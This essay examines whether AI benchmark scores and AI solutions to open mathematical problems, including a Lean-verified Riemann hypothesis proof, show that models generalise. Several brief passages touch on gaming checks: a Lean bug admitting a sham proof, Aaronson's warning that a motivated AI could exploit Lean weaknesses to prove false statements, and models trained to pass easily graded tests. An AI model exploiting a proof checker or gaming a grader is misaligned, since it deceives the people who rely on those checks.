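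A test can also be useful without measuring quite the right thing. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts some outcome that people measure separately. Three days after publishing her post, Bouchard added a note that she had been treating this and construct validity as one concept. A forecaster mainly needs criterion validity. If the same improvements in training raise both FrontierMath scores and research ability, the scores will predict research ability even if the problems are a poor imitation of research. In December 2025, nobody could check this properly, because there was too little AI research in mathematics to compare with the scores.

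As an example from another field, Bouchard argued that language models had mastered the building blocks of translation, yet demand for human translators was still growing two to three years after GPT-4. This is a good reason for caution about jobs, but weaker evidence about what the models can do, because demand also depends on prices, how much text people want translated and who takes responsibility for mistakes.

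### What chess programs prove about other tests

Bouchard's strongest argument was that a person may need creativity to play chess at grandmaster level, but a computer does not. She connected this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard can be easy for machines, and vice versa. Under her post, she called the evidence "asymmetric". If computers could not play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against imminent artificial general intelligence, but the fact that they can is not strong evidence for it.

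The defender replied that anyone could use this argument against any test, because two abilities that go together in people may always turn out not to in machines. If that possibility is enough to dismiss a result, then only the real task counts, and nobody can have evidence that a machine is about to do something until it has done it. The defender asked what test would be better than FrontierMath, short of producing an important new proof. Bouchard did not describe one. She said that a system that behaved like a curious toddler or cat would impress her more than one that behaved like a mathematician, and that the defender's complaint was itself too general, since it would protect any test from any criticism.

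Both arguments are partly right, and a little probability theory shows where they meet. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that models will soon do publishable research. They expect models on course for this to reach a high score with probability 90%, and models that are not on course to reach it with probability 30%. By Bayes' rule, a high score raises their estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%.

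If the models fail to reach the score, the estimate drops to about 3%. Failure is more informative than success here, as Bouchard said. If models that were not on course would get a high score 85% of the time, success would barely raise the estimate, to 21%.

But the asymmetry cannot be total, because the estimate before the test has to equal the average of the two possible estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. If a bad result would lower the estimate, a good one must raise it at least slightly. Someone who would have treated failure on FrontierMath as evidence against AI mathematicians therefore has to treat success as some evidence for them.

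The remaining dispute is over the 30%, the chance that a model with no prospect of doing research would score well anyway. For chess, the equivalent figure turned out to be close to 100%, because a program can win by searching through positions under fixed rules. It is harder to think of a method that would solve a wide range of problems that mathematicians designed to resemble their work, yet be useless for the work itself.

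### How the forecast turned out

The defender gave AI a 60% chance of producing proofs important enough for credible mid-ranking journals within six to seven years. The defender then remembered an earlier forecast that models would take about five years to master FrontierMath, and widened the range to six to nine years to leave time between mastering the test and contributing to research.

Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* reports that models solved between six and eight of the ten questions in First Proof, the February 2026 challenge, though there was no official grading. In April, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI. Epoch AI found that by August the figure was 25%, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of this rise may reflect a greater willingness to disclose AI use. The evidence from the Riemann proof, which came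 before the end of the year, does not depend on such disclosures.

The forecast was not strictly wrong, because a 60% chance of success within six or seven years allows for success in the first year. But the reasoning behind it was much too cautious. So was Litt's July 2025 comment, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon.

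Bouchard wrote that she knew of no language model that had produced a novel, correct idea of any note in any academic or technical field, and she used this to argue that good scores do not lead to original work. That claim no longer holds, because mathematics now provides clear counterexamples. Her doubt about any link between FrontierMath and research also looks much less justified, although one success does not show how reliable the link is. She made no forecast about AI in mathematics that these results could contradict.

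Her general point about chess and Moravec's paradox still holds, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that the methods behind it resemble a mathematician's. Her warning that a system capable of such proofs may lack a mathematician's other abilities also still applies. A mathematician quoted in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* said that solving every problem in Epoch AI's newer collection of unsolved problems would put AI at or beyond the research frontier only "for a certain type of question".

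Bouchard also allowed that FrontierMath scores might lead to real research. She said the breakthrough would then be like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which mattered a great deal in one field and little in others. The comparison was wrong about the technology, because AlphaFold is a specialised system, while Claude, which produced the Riemann proof, is a general language model that people also use to write programs and prose. She may still be right that the effects will be mostly limited to one field, since a result in mathematics alone cannot show how far the skill extends.

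### Predicting results from ability profiles

If benchmarks often measure the wrong thing, one remedy is to work out what each question requires. A team led by the University of Cambridge did this in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), from Cambridge Judge Business School, summarises the study.

The method, called ADeLe, scores the demands of each task on 18 scales, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. The researchers run a model on many scored tasks and record how well it performs at different levels of demand. They then compare the resulting ability profile with the demands of a new task to predict whether the model will succeed.

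A test of "reasoning" might include one puzzle that needs a single easy inference and some obscure knowledge, and another that needs a long chain of inferences but no special knowledge. A model with wide knowledge and moderate reasoning ability would probably pass the first and fail the second. A profile that rated its knowledge and reasoning separately would show why, but an overall score of 50% would not.

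The researchers found that existing benchmarks often test abilities other than the ones their designers intended, which supports Bouchard's complaint. They also concluded that people who say models can reason and people who say they cannot are both partly right, because the two groups rely on tests of very different difficulty. However, the method extracts information from benchmark questions and uses it to make predictions about unfamiliar tasks. Cambridge Judge Business School describes these predictions as accurate but gives no success rate. Test results can apparently help predict performance on tasks outside the test, provided that somebody has analysed both.

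That condition is hard to meet for research, because someone has to score a task's demands before the model attempts it, and nobody knows how much reasoning an open problem demands until it is solved. Litt told Epoch AI that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the structure of its proof. He considered this dangerous when judging a model, because people can look at any proof it finds and decide that the problem was never that hard.

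A profile also describes only one model, so each new model needs a new set of runs. A study published in April 2026 cannot describe models released later that year. Unfamiliar tasks are also not necessarily unusually hard, so a profile built from exam questions may predict the model's results on other exam questions well but be little help in predicting its result on a problem harder than any of them.

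### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

Moravec's paradox also implies that a system can prove theorems and fail at things that people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures with 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

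The Google researchers started from elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media. They wrote new questions, each aimed at a single skill, and gave them to five models current in May and June 2026. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that ordinary people could relate to it, and that a wrong answer from a leading model would be shocking.

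Each surviving question has three variants, which change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). This is the smallest kind of novelty, a new item of a familiar type. The researchers tested whether a model succeeds consistently, across repeated runs and all four versions, as well as whether it can solve a problem at least once.

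Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and got at least some questions right in every family. On the strict measure of consistency, these five averaged 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all the models, the gap between what a model solved at least once and what it solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

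For the best models, random errors explain much of the drop from about 97% to about 86%. A model that gives a wrong answer at random 3% of the time gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop is therefore mainly the result of a small error rate adding up over several answers, not a sign of a further weakness that appears when the wording changes.

The questions were also chosen because models had trouble with them, so the scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text and symbols. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a similar example. Epoch AI staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The top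 models scored around 40%, though people seemed able to finish the task in well under half an hour.

These failures show that a system can succeed at hard mathematics and still fail at easier tasks, which is a limit on generalisation. They are weak evidence against the mathematical results themselves, which depend much more on text and symbols than on pictures. Occasional mistakes do little harm when a proof checker can reject them, but in a long task without a checker, a single unnoticed error can spoil the result.

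How often models notice their own errors therefore matters. Epoch AI suspects that they will usually catch trivial mistakes during real work, even if they miss them on a quick first answer. Kelly and colleagues consider consistency essential for work people want to automate, but they tested single answers rather than long tasks, so their results do not show how often models would catch their mistakes in longer work.

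### ARC-AGI and tests that are meant to last

People often challenge sceptics to design a benchmark that current models will not master until somebody makes a fundamental advance. If the models generalise poorly, the argument goes, this should be possible, yet people keep trying and the models keep mastering the tests within a year or so.

ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles based on Chollet's ideas about intelligence, is the best-known attempt. A reader commenting on Bouchard's post quoted scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then, in December 2024, o3 reached 87.5% with repeated attempts. The reader had once agreed with Bouchard that artificial general intelligence was far off, and gave this jump as one reason for changing their mind.

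The designers have since changed the test a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games that the player has to work out without instructions. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that helps models act in visual environments, describes how the organisers set the human standard. They recruited 486 members of the public and had ten first-time players try each game, with a limit of 30 minutes. They kept a game only if at least two players independently completed every level.

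The human standard for a level is the upper median of the number of actions taken by the first-time players who completed it. If four players finished in 20, 26, 34 and 50 actions, the standard would be 34. Counting actions comes closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than counting correct answers does, because it measures how quickly a player learns an unfamiliar game. The standard makes humans look somewhat better than they are, since it excludes players who never finished the level, and as few as two of the ten may have completed the whole game.

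In May 2026, Epoch AI declared the older type of reasoning test obsolete. These tests used only text, were easy to grade, took experts no more than several hours, and were designed on the assumption that experts would outperform AI systems. Epoch AI advised giving up at least one of those features. It still considered visual and game-based tests, including ARC-AGI, far from exhausted.

Another way to make a test hard is to reject any question that a leading AI model can answer. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, did this (University of Sydney, 2026). They had a good reason, since models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026).

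This kind of filtering makes later progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the organisers keep only the 200 or so that it gets wrong on its first attempt. If the same model takes the resulting test, it will get about 160 right, so its score will rise from 0% to 80% even though it has not improved. The effect is smaller in practice because real questions differ in difficulty and the organisers used several models, but some of the early gains on any filtered test will come from it.

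A more fundamental reply from sceptics is that the program that grades a benchmark can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, so developers can train models to pass tests that are easy to grade. Researchers also tend to avoid tests that are hard to grade. In one online discussion, a sceptic suggested testing models by having them play new computer games against average people, find and complete paid work on freelance platforms, or take a degree at a remote university. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that existing tests were limited in this way and wanted to measure the first two.

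Easy grading cannot be the whole explanation, because a program could grade ARC-AGI from the start, yet language models made almost no progress on it for four years. Kelly and colleagues' questions about mugs and neon signs also have definite answers. But the reply points to a serious gap in the evidence. Every automatically graded benchmark consists of checkable problems, so however many of these benchmarks are mastered, the scores cannot show whether the models can solve hard problems in general or only checkable ones.

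Only tests with hard-to-check answers can show whether success in mathematics carries over to tasks of that kind, and these tests need human judges. Epoch AI suggests using judges from places where people already assess each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Researchers could submit a model's paper to a machine-learning conference and see whether it wins the best-paper award, or send its article to a law review or its story to a writing competition. Such tests are slow and expensive, and the judges will sometimes disagree.

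## What solving an open mathematical problem shows

The best argument that AI systems generalise comes from open problems, which have no published answer to copy. When a model finds a correct proof that specialists had looked for and failed to find, it cannot have taken that proof from its training data. If the developer also did not build the model for that particular problem, the model must have done something that nobody had shown it how to do.

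If those four claims are true, the conclusion follows, but it is fairly modest. A proof can be new even if every step uses a known method, so the model may only have combined known methods in a new way. Some of the claims are also easier to establish than others. People can check whether a proof is new and correct, and by the end of 2026 many cases had passed both checks. There is more room for dispute about how hard specialists had tried and what counts as building a model for a problem.

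### Answers that were already in the literature

In 2025, a prominent claim of this kind turned out to rest on old papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists the many open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's models found answers to ten problems marked as open, mostly by searching the literature. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck announced this in a misleading tweet that many people took as a claim of new proofs. The tweet led to a public quarrel with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

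On such a list, "open" only means that the person who keeps it doesn't know of an answer. An old paper may contain one in different terminology, or as a step towards something else. Finding that paper can save mathematicians a lot of work, but doesn't show that the model could have solved the problem itself.

Over the following months, the models began to find answers themselves. In January 2026, Storyboard18 reported that several Erdős problems had moved from "open" to "solved", some because a model had made progress by itself and others because it had found earlier work. Bubeck later counted more than ten new solutions worth publishing in journals. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* records that in May an OpenAI model settled a question about distances between points that Erdős had posed in 1946.

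Gowers (2026) writes in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that mathematicians could at first laugh off AI solutions to open problems, because the answer was often in the literature or followed very easily from something that was. By May 2026, however, he had heard that a model would probably spot an easy solution that people had missed. When a model's argument looked clever, a closer look often turned up precedents for it.

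Gowers tried this himself with a question from the mathematician Mel Nathanson. The sumset of a set of whole numbers contains every sum of two of its members, including each member added to itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has the sumset {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, which has 7 members, the fewest possible for a set of four numbers. The sumset of {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 members, the most possible. Nathanson had proved that sets of k numbers from the range 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 can have sumsets of every size between the two extremes, and he asked whether a smaller range would be enough.

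After 17 minutes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a construction whose range grows only in proportion to k². For k = 20, Nathanson's range goes up to about a million, while k² is 400. As Gowers reads it, Nathanson's proof in effect uses powers of 2 to get many different sums. The model used more compact sets with the same property, such as {0, 1, 4, 6}, which also has 10 different sums. The answer was new, but its main ingredient was a kind of set that mathematicians have long known about.

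The model then worked on sums of more than two numbers, for which Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proved an exponential bound. It replaced this with a polynomial bound in under two hours, with no mathematical input from Gowers. As far as Rajagopal could tell, the key idea was completely original, although most of the proof closely followed his own. Gowers thought the result was worth a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis. He also pointed out that much of human mathematics combines existing knowledge.

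Problems whose answers exist but have never been published are a cleaner test of novelty. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 used such problems, as The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* explains. At least a couple of them had been open for years before their authors solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). People at OpenAI broke the rules by guiding the model during its first attempts. That makes it harder to say how much the model did alone, but it doesn't make it any more likely that the answers were in its training data.

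The original objection, that the models find answers in old papers, was right about many of the 2025 cases but cannot explain those of 2026. The models still often take the ingredients of their solutions from the literature.

### The Navier–Stokes result and its human sources

The same issue arose in September 2026 over a much more famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can have a "blow-up", meaning that it breaks down after a finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. In the version "with forcing", an external force also acts on the fluid, and anyone trying to construct a blow-up can choose that force.

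Tristan Buckmaster announced a blow-up with forcing for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. He had found it with Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who later released the Riemann proof. The day after Buckmaster's announcement, OpenAI announced a blow-up with forcing for the Navier–Stokes equations that an internal model had found. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's account that OpenAI used 10,000 agents working together and computing power that cost millions of dollars.

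Nobody had published such a blow-up before, so the model cannot have looked up the answer, but it could have built on earlier work. Buckmaster, speaking about his own work with Alpöge, gave considerable credit for the blow-up construction to two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. It is less clear how much OpenAI's model relied on the same ideas.

Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, sees this debt as support for his view that mathematicians should receive a language model's new mathematical ideas with communal pride. He borrows from the social scientist Henry Farrell and colleagues the idea that large models are a "cultural and social technology" that lets people use information that others have accumulated. On this view, a model's output belongs to the community whose work it draws on, and its value lies in the understanding that mathematicians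 gain by working through it.

Guillen opened his essay by imagining the news that a model had settled the Navier–Stokes question and where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie. The forced Navier–Stokes result came out before he finished the essay, and the Riemann proof followed ten weeks later.

Guillen's view explains well where the ingredients come from and why their authors deserve credit. It does much less to explain how a model gets from those ingredients to a theorem that none of those authors had proved. A library also makes accumulated information available, but it does not produce proofs. Someone can therefore accept everything he says about credit and still think that the model generalised.

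The forced result also leaves a harder problem open to dispute, because a real fluid might never experience the force that the proof requires. In November, mathematicians announced AI-assisted results without forcing. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Terence Tao's assessment that the Euler and Navier–Stokes proofs were both readable, but the Navier–Stokes proof was incomplete.

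### Whether the proofs are correct

Mathematicians used to depend on referees to judge whether a proof was correct, and a busy referee can miss an error in a long one. The proof language Lean has made correctness much easier to settle, but a Lean file still needs checking. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London writes on the Xena blog that someone has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves the statement in question, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean itself.

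Even compiling the code can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Bugs are also a danger. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that allowed a very short sham proof of the theorem to appear in Lean as checked. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The best protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

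In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted on 20 November that so far nobody had had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had needed retraction. He also warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use Lean's remaining weaknesses to prove a false statement, but he saw no sign that this was happening.

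In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such theorems, but says he does not know them to be true until he has studied them and convinced himself. This is a reasonable standard for a mathematician who wants to use a result, but the question of generalisation only requires the proof to be correct, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

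When a result comes with both a written proof and a Lean proof, the two may differ. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A model that translates a written argument into Lean may repair or replace parts of it. The Lean proof still certifies the theorem it states, but it does not establish that the written argument is correct, and readers who want to know how the model solved the problem may be studying the wrong proof.

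Lean has also changed when mathematicians announce results. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), they now use it as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing an explanation. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not yet verified it.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers with results on 372 problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says only that the results came from an "internal frontier model". The company told *Scientific American* that a single agent had produced almost all of the results from a single prompt, whereas in September it had used 10,000 agents.

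Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, collected the main figures four days later.

| | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a reported result | 372 |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | another 27% |
| Counterexamples | 78, or 21% |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | 42% |
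| Average computing time per result | about 3 hours |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Other proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

The first row is the most unusual because the company reported roughly how many problems it had tried. Tao had complained in the spring that many failures went unreported. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. It fully solved about 234, or 6%.

Nobody had solved these problems before, so a 6% success rate is more impressive than it would be on an exam. Leech and colleagues count 90 of them among the 500 that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics, and consider at least three worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the field. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI picked the 4,000 problems, which makes the rate harder to interpret. Success would be easier on a list with many neglected problems than on a list of famous ones.

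Three hours of computing is surprisingly little. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. This excludes the computing used on failed attempts. If the model spent as long on each of the 4,000 problems, the cost per reported result would be about eleven times as high. Even that is cheap compared with a specialist's salary for the months such a problem might take.

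The share of counterexamples matters because they can be easier to find than proofs. For example, one graph (a network of points and lines) is enough to disprove a statement about all graphs, and a computer can often find it by testing candidates. Proving the statement requires an argument that covers infinitely many graphs. Since 79% of the results were not counterexamples, searching for counterexamples cannot account for most of the release.

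The best results are more certain than the release as a whole. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours of the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard traces the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three papers had Lean code.

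The low count of three withdrawals out of 722 in the first week mostly reflects how little mathematicians had read by then, since they needed months to read everything. Leech and colleagues regard the 14 repairs as normal for research at this level. Somewhat fewer than 42% of the papers have a certified main theorem, because some of the Lean files that Buzzard examined cover only a secondary result.

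Errors can also spread from one paper to another. One of the papers concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The model's 62-page answer relies on two other new results from the same release, and a mistake in either would undermine it. No one had confirmed either result by 10 October.

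These doubts affect individual papers much more than the general argument. Even if every result without a Lean certificate were wrong, well over a hundred correct answers to open problems would remain.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The October release contained a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI says it obtained this result outside its standard procedure. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from a well-understood set of "trivial" zeros, all of them were known to have a real part between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that these other zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8.

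The gap between OpenAI's October result and the Riemann hypothesis can be seen in the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x. Leaving out some smaller factors, OpenAI's result limits the error in that estimate to x^(7/8), while the hypothesis would limit it to x^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴, and the estimate could be off by about 10²¹ under OpenAI's result but only about 10¹² under the hypothesis.

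Alpöge announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, which Maier (2026) describes in detail in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The archive has 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. It also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that govern the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

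#### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge traces the argument to a method Stepanov devised for a similar problem about equations over finite number systems. The method relies on the fact that a polynomial can have the same root more than once. For example, (x − 3)² has the root 3 with multiplicity 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counted with multiplicity.

Suppose a mathematician wants to show that a set of N points is small, and constructs a polynomial of degree d that has a root of multiplicity m at each point. Then mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m, and a higher multiplicity gives a better bound. But the polynomial's derivative is also zero at a repeated root, and Alpöge says that using this method over the integers would be something like differentiating whole numbers.

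In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had Claude work with him on combining two ideas from a much simpler setting, and guided it to the right analogue of that setting. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn a highly symmetric function attached to one mathematical group into one attached to another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, it proposed a chain of √X lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

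The proof is therefore not an example of a model solving a problem by itself. Torres cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the single prompts that produced most of OpenAI's October results. The proof also drew on other people's work. Alpöge's timeline of the final stage starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

The claim of novelty is easiest to accept in this case. An overlooked paper could already answer an obscure Erdős problem, but a correct published solution to the most famous problem in mathematics would have been noticed. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft had not been published before, and within about eight hours several people had reported problems in it that AI models had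 helped them find.

The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude had presumably read much of that work, so many of the argument's ingredients were probably familiar to it.

#### Independent checks

By 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities were ready to certify the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The checkers ran on this file, which contains only the raw proof, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

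Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, the last version with the bug that Trail of Bits described. This made the results from separate checkers particularly important, and all of them accepted the proof. One of these checkers, nanoda, is written in another language. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

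Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work on computers at the University of Waterloo. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and nanoda found no error in the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version shortened with Claude to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. The next day it passed every check, including those by six kernels.

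#### A proof without a readable account

When Maier wrote about the proof on 23 November, nobody could explain it from beginning to end, not even Alpöge, who admitted he had not mastered large parts. He and Claude had drafted a version in ordinary prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. Its 265-page second version, dated 22 November, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so the gaps in the guide show how much of the proof people had yet to put into words.

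Although this lack of understanding does not weaken the case that the proof is correct, it makes it hard to judge how much of the proof is new, since someone would have to compare its ideas with earlier ones. Until someone does, the best evidence about its central idea is Alpöge's account. He had the expertise to recognise a surprising suggestion, but he also had an interest in his employer's success.

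### How hard the problems were and what the models were built for

Specialists had certainly tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was open for 167 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that people had named it in advance as a warning sign of powerful AI, so nobody can say that they chose it only after it was solved. The claim that specialists had tried and failed is much weaker for many other problems. Gowers explains that a paper on a new topic in combinatorics may raise too many questions for its author to spend even a week on each, so some of them will probably be easy.

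Whether the developers built their models for these problems depends on how narrowly one defines "these problems". Nobody trained Claude on proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, because there were none. But developers train their models on large numbers of mathematical problems. OpenAI has also published its prompts for only ten of the October results. The models were general ones trained intensively on mathematics. Their success shows that this training generalises to mathematical problems far harder than those with known answers, but it doesn't by itself show that the training generalises outside mathematics.

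Bubeck and his colleague Ernest Ryu, the mathematician who used ChatGPT on a 42-year-old problem, think that success on hard mathematical problems shows that AI systems generalise. In an OpenAI podcast that The Decoder summarises, they argue that mathematics is a good test of general reasoning and a good way to train it.

They say mathematics tests long, consistent reasoning. One mistake can ruin a proof, so a system that completes long proofs must be able to find and fix its own errors. The problems are clearly stated, and people seldom disagree about whether an answer is right. Bubeck measures progress by how long a person would have to think to do the same work. He estimates that models could match minutes of a student's thinking two years earlier and can now match days or even a week.

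Solving an open problem is weaker evidence that a model can find its own errors than it may seem, because the model may have had help. Ryu had made no progress in more than 40 hours without AI, but when he worked with ChatGPT, he caught the mistakes himself. When a model works with Lean, the kernel can reject a faulty step and the model can try again. A finished proof then shows that the model eventually found steps that worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could have recognised the bad ones unaided. October's results without Lean code might be better evidence of that ability, but only if nobody at OpenAI had used another checker to filter out the failures.

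Training on mathematics is supposed to give models ways of reasoning that they can also use in biology or materials science. Bubeck compares this to education, where students learn mathematics because it forces them to think logically, even if they will never write another proof. He adds that OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics, so progress in other sciences should follow.

A general training method can still produce a narrow skill. The same reinforcement learning could train one model to write proofs and another to play chess, and nobody would expect the chess model to do biology. Transfer depends on whether practice on proofs changes how a model reasons about other things, and the comparison with students makes that plausible but doesn't show it. Bubeck and Ryu also work for a company that hopes to sell an automated researcher. Their argument gives a reason to expect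 transfer from mathematics to the other sciences, but experiments on other kinds of task would have to confirm it.

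## How problems were selected and what earlier models could do

The public usually learns of an AI system's attempt at an open problem only if the attempt succeeds. Even if every announced proof is new and correct, the announcements can therefore give a badly mistaken idea of how often the system succeeds.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems, so it solves about ten. If its developer publishes those ten proofs without mentioning the 990 failures, the announcement will look the same as one from a developer whose model solved all ten problems it tried. A mathematician with a similar problem could rely on the second model, but the first would have only a 1% chance of solving it. This distortion is called a selection effect. The first developer's announcement omits the solve rate, which is the share of attempted problems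 that the model solved.

Even when the solve rate is known to be 1%, the model might have a 1% chance of solving each problem, or it might be able to solve 1% of the problems and have no real chance at the rest. A hundred more attempts at each unsolved problem would show which is true, because they would solve about 63% of those problems in the first case and none in the second.

Terence Tao discussed what announcements of AI solutions often leave out in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom's summary in *FrontierMath Erdős* lists the failures, the full cost, the amount of expert guidance and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems.

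OpenAI's results of August 2026 had several of these gaps. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as "a selection" of what an unreleased model had found. OpenAI said that each result had cost less than $2,000, but as Willison (2026) pointed out, it did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The number theorist Frank Calegari later passed on a rumour on his blog, Persiflage, that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, though he did not know how good the source was (*OpenAI, updated*, 2026). If the rumour is true, the solve rate was about 2%, and if failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost up to about $100,000.

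For its October release, OpenAI consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and published statistics on its attempts. It obtained 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a solve rate of 9.3%. The rate falls to 5.9% counting only full solutions, and to 3.9% counting only results with a complete Lean certificate. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates are weak evidence of whether the model improved, because nobody outside the company knows how hard either list of problems was.

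The solutions are valid even if the solve rate is low. Epoch AI describes the best results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, and one correct proof is enough to show this. The solve rate matters for predicting whether AI will solve the next hard problem.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This was the first such result to persuade many mathematicians.

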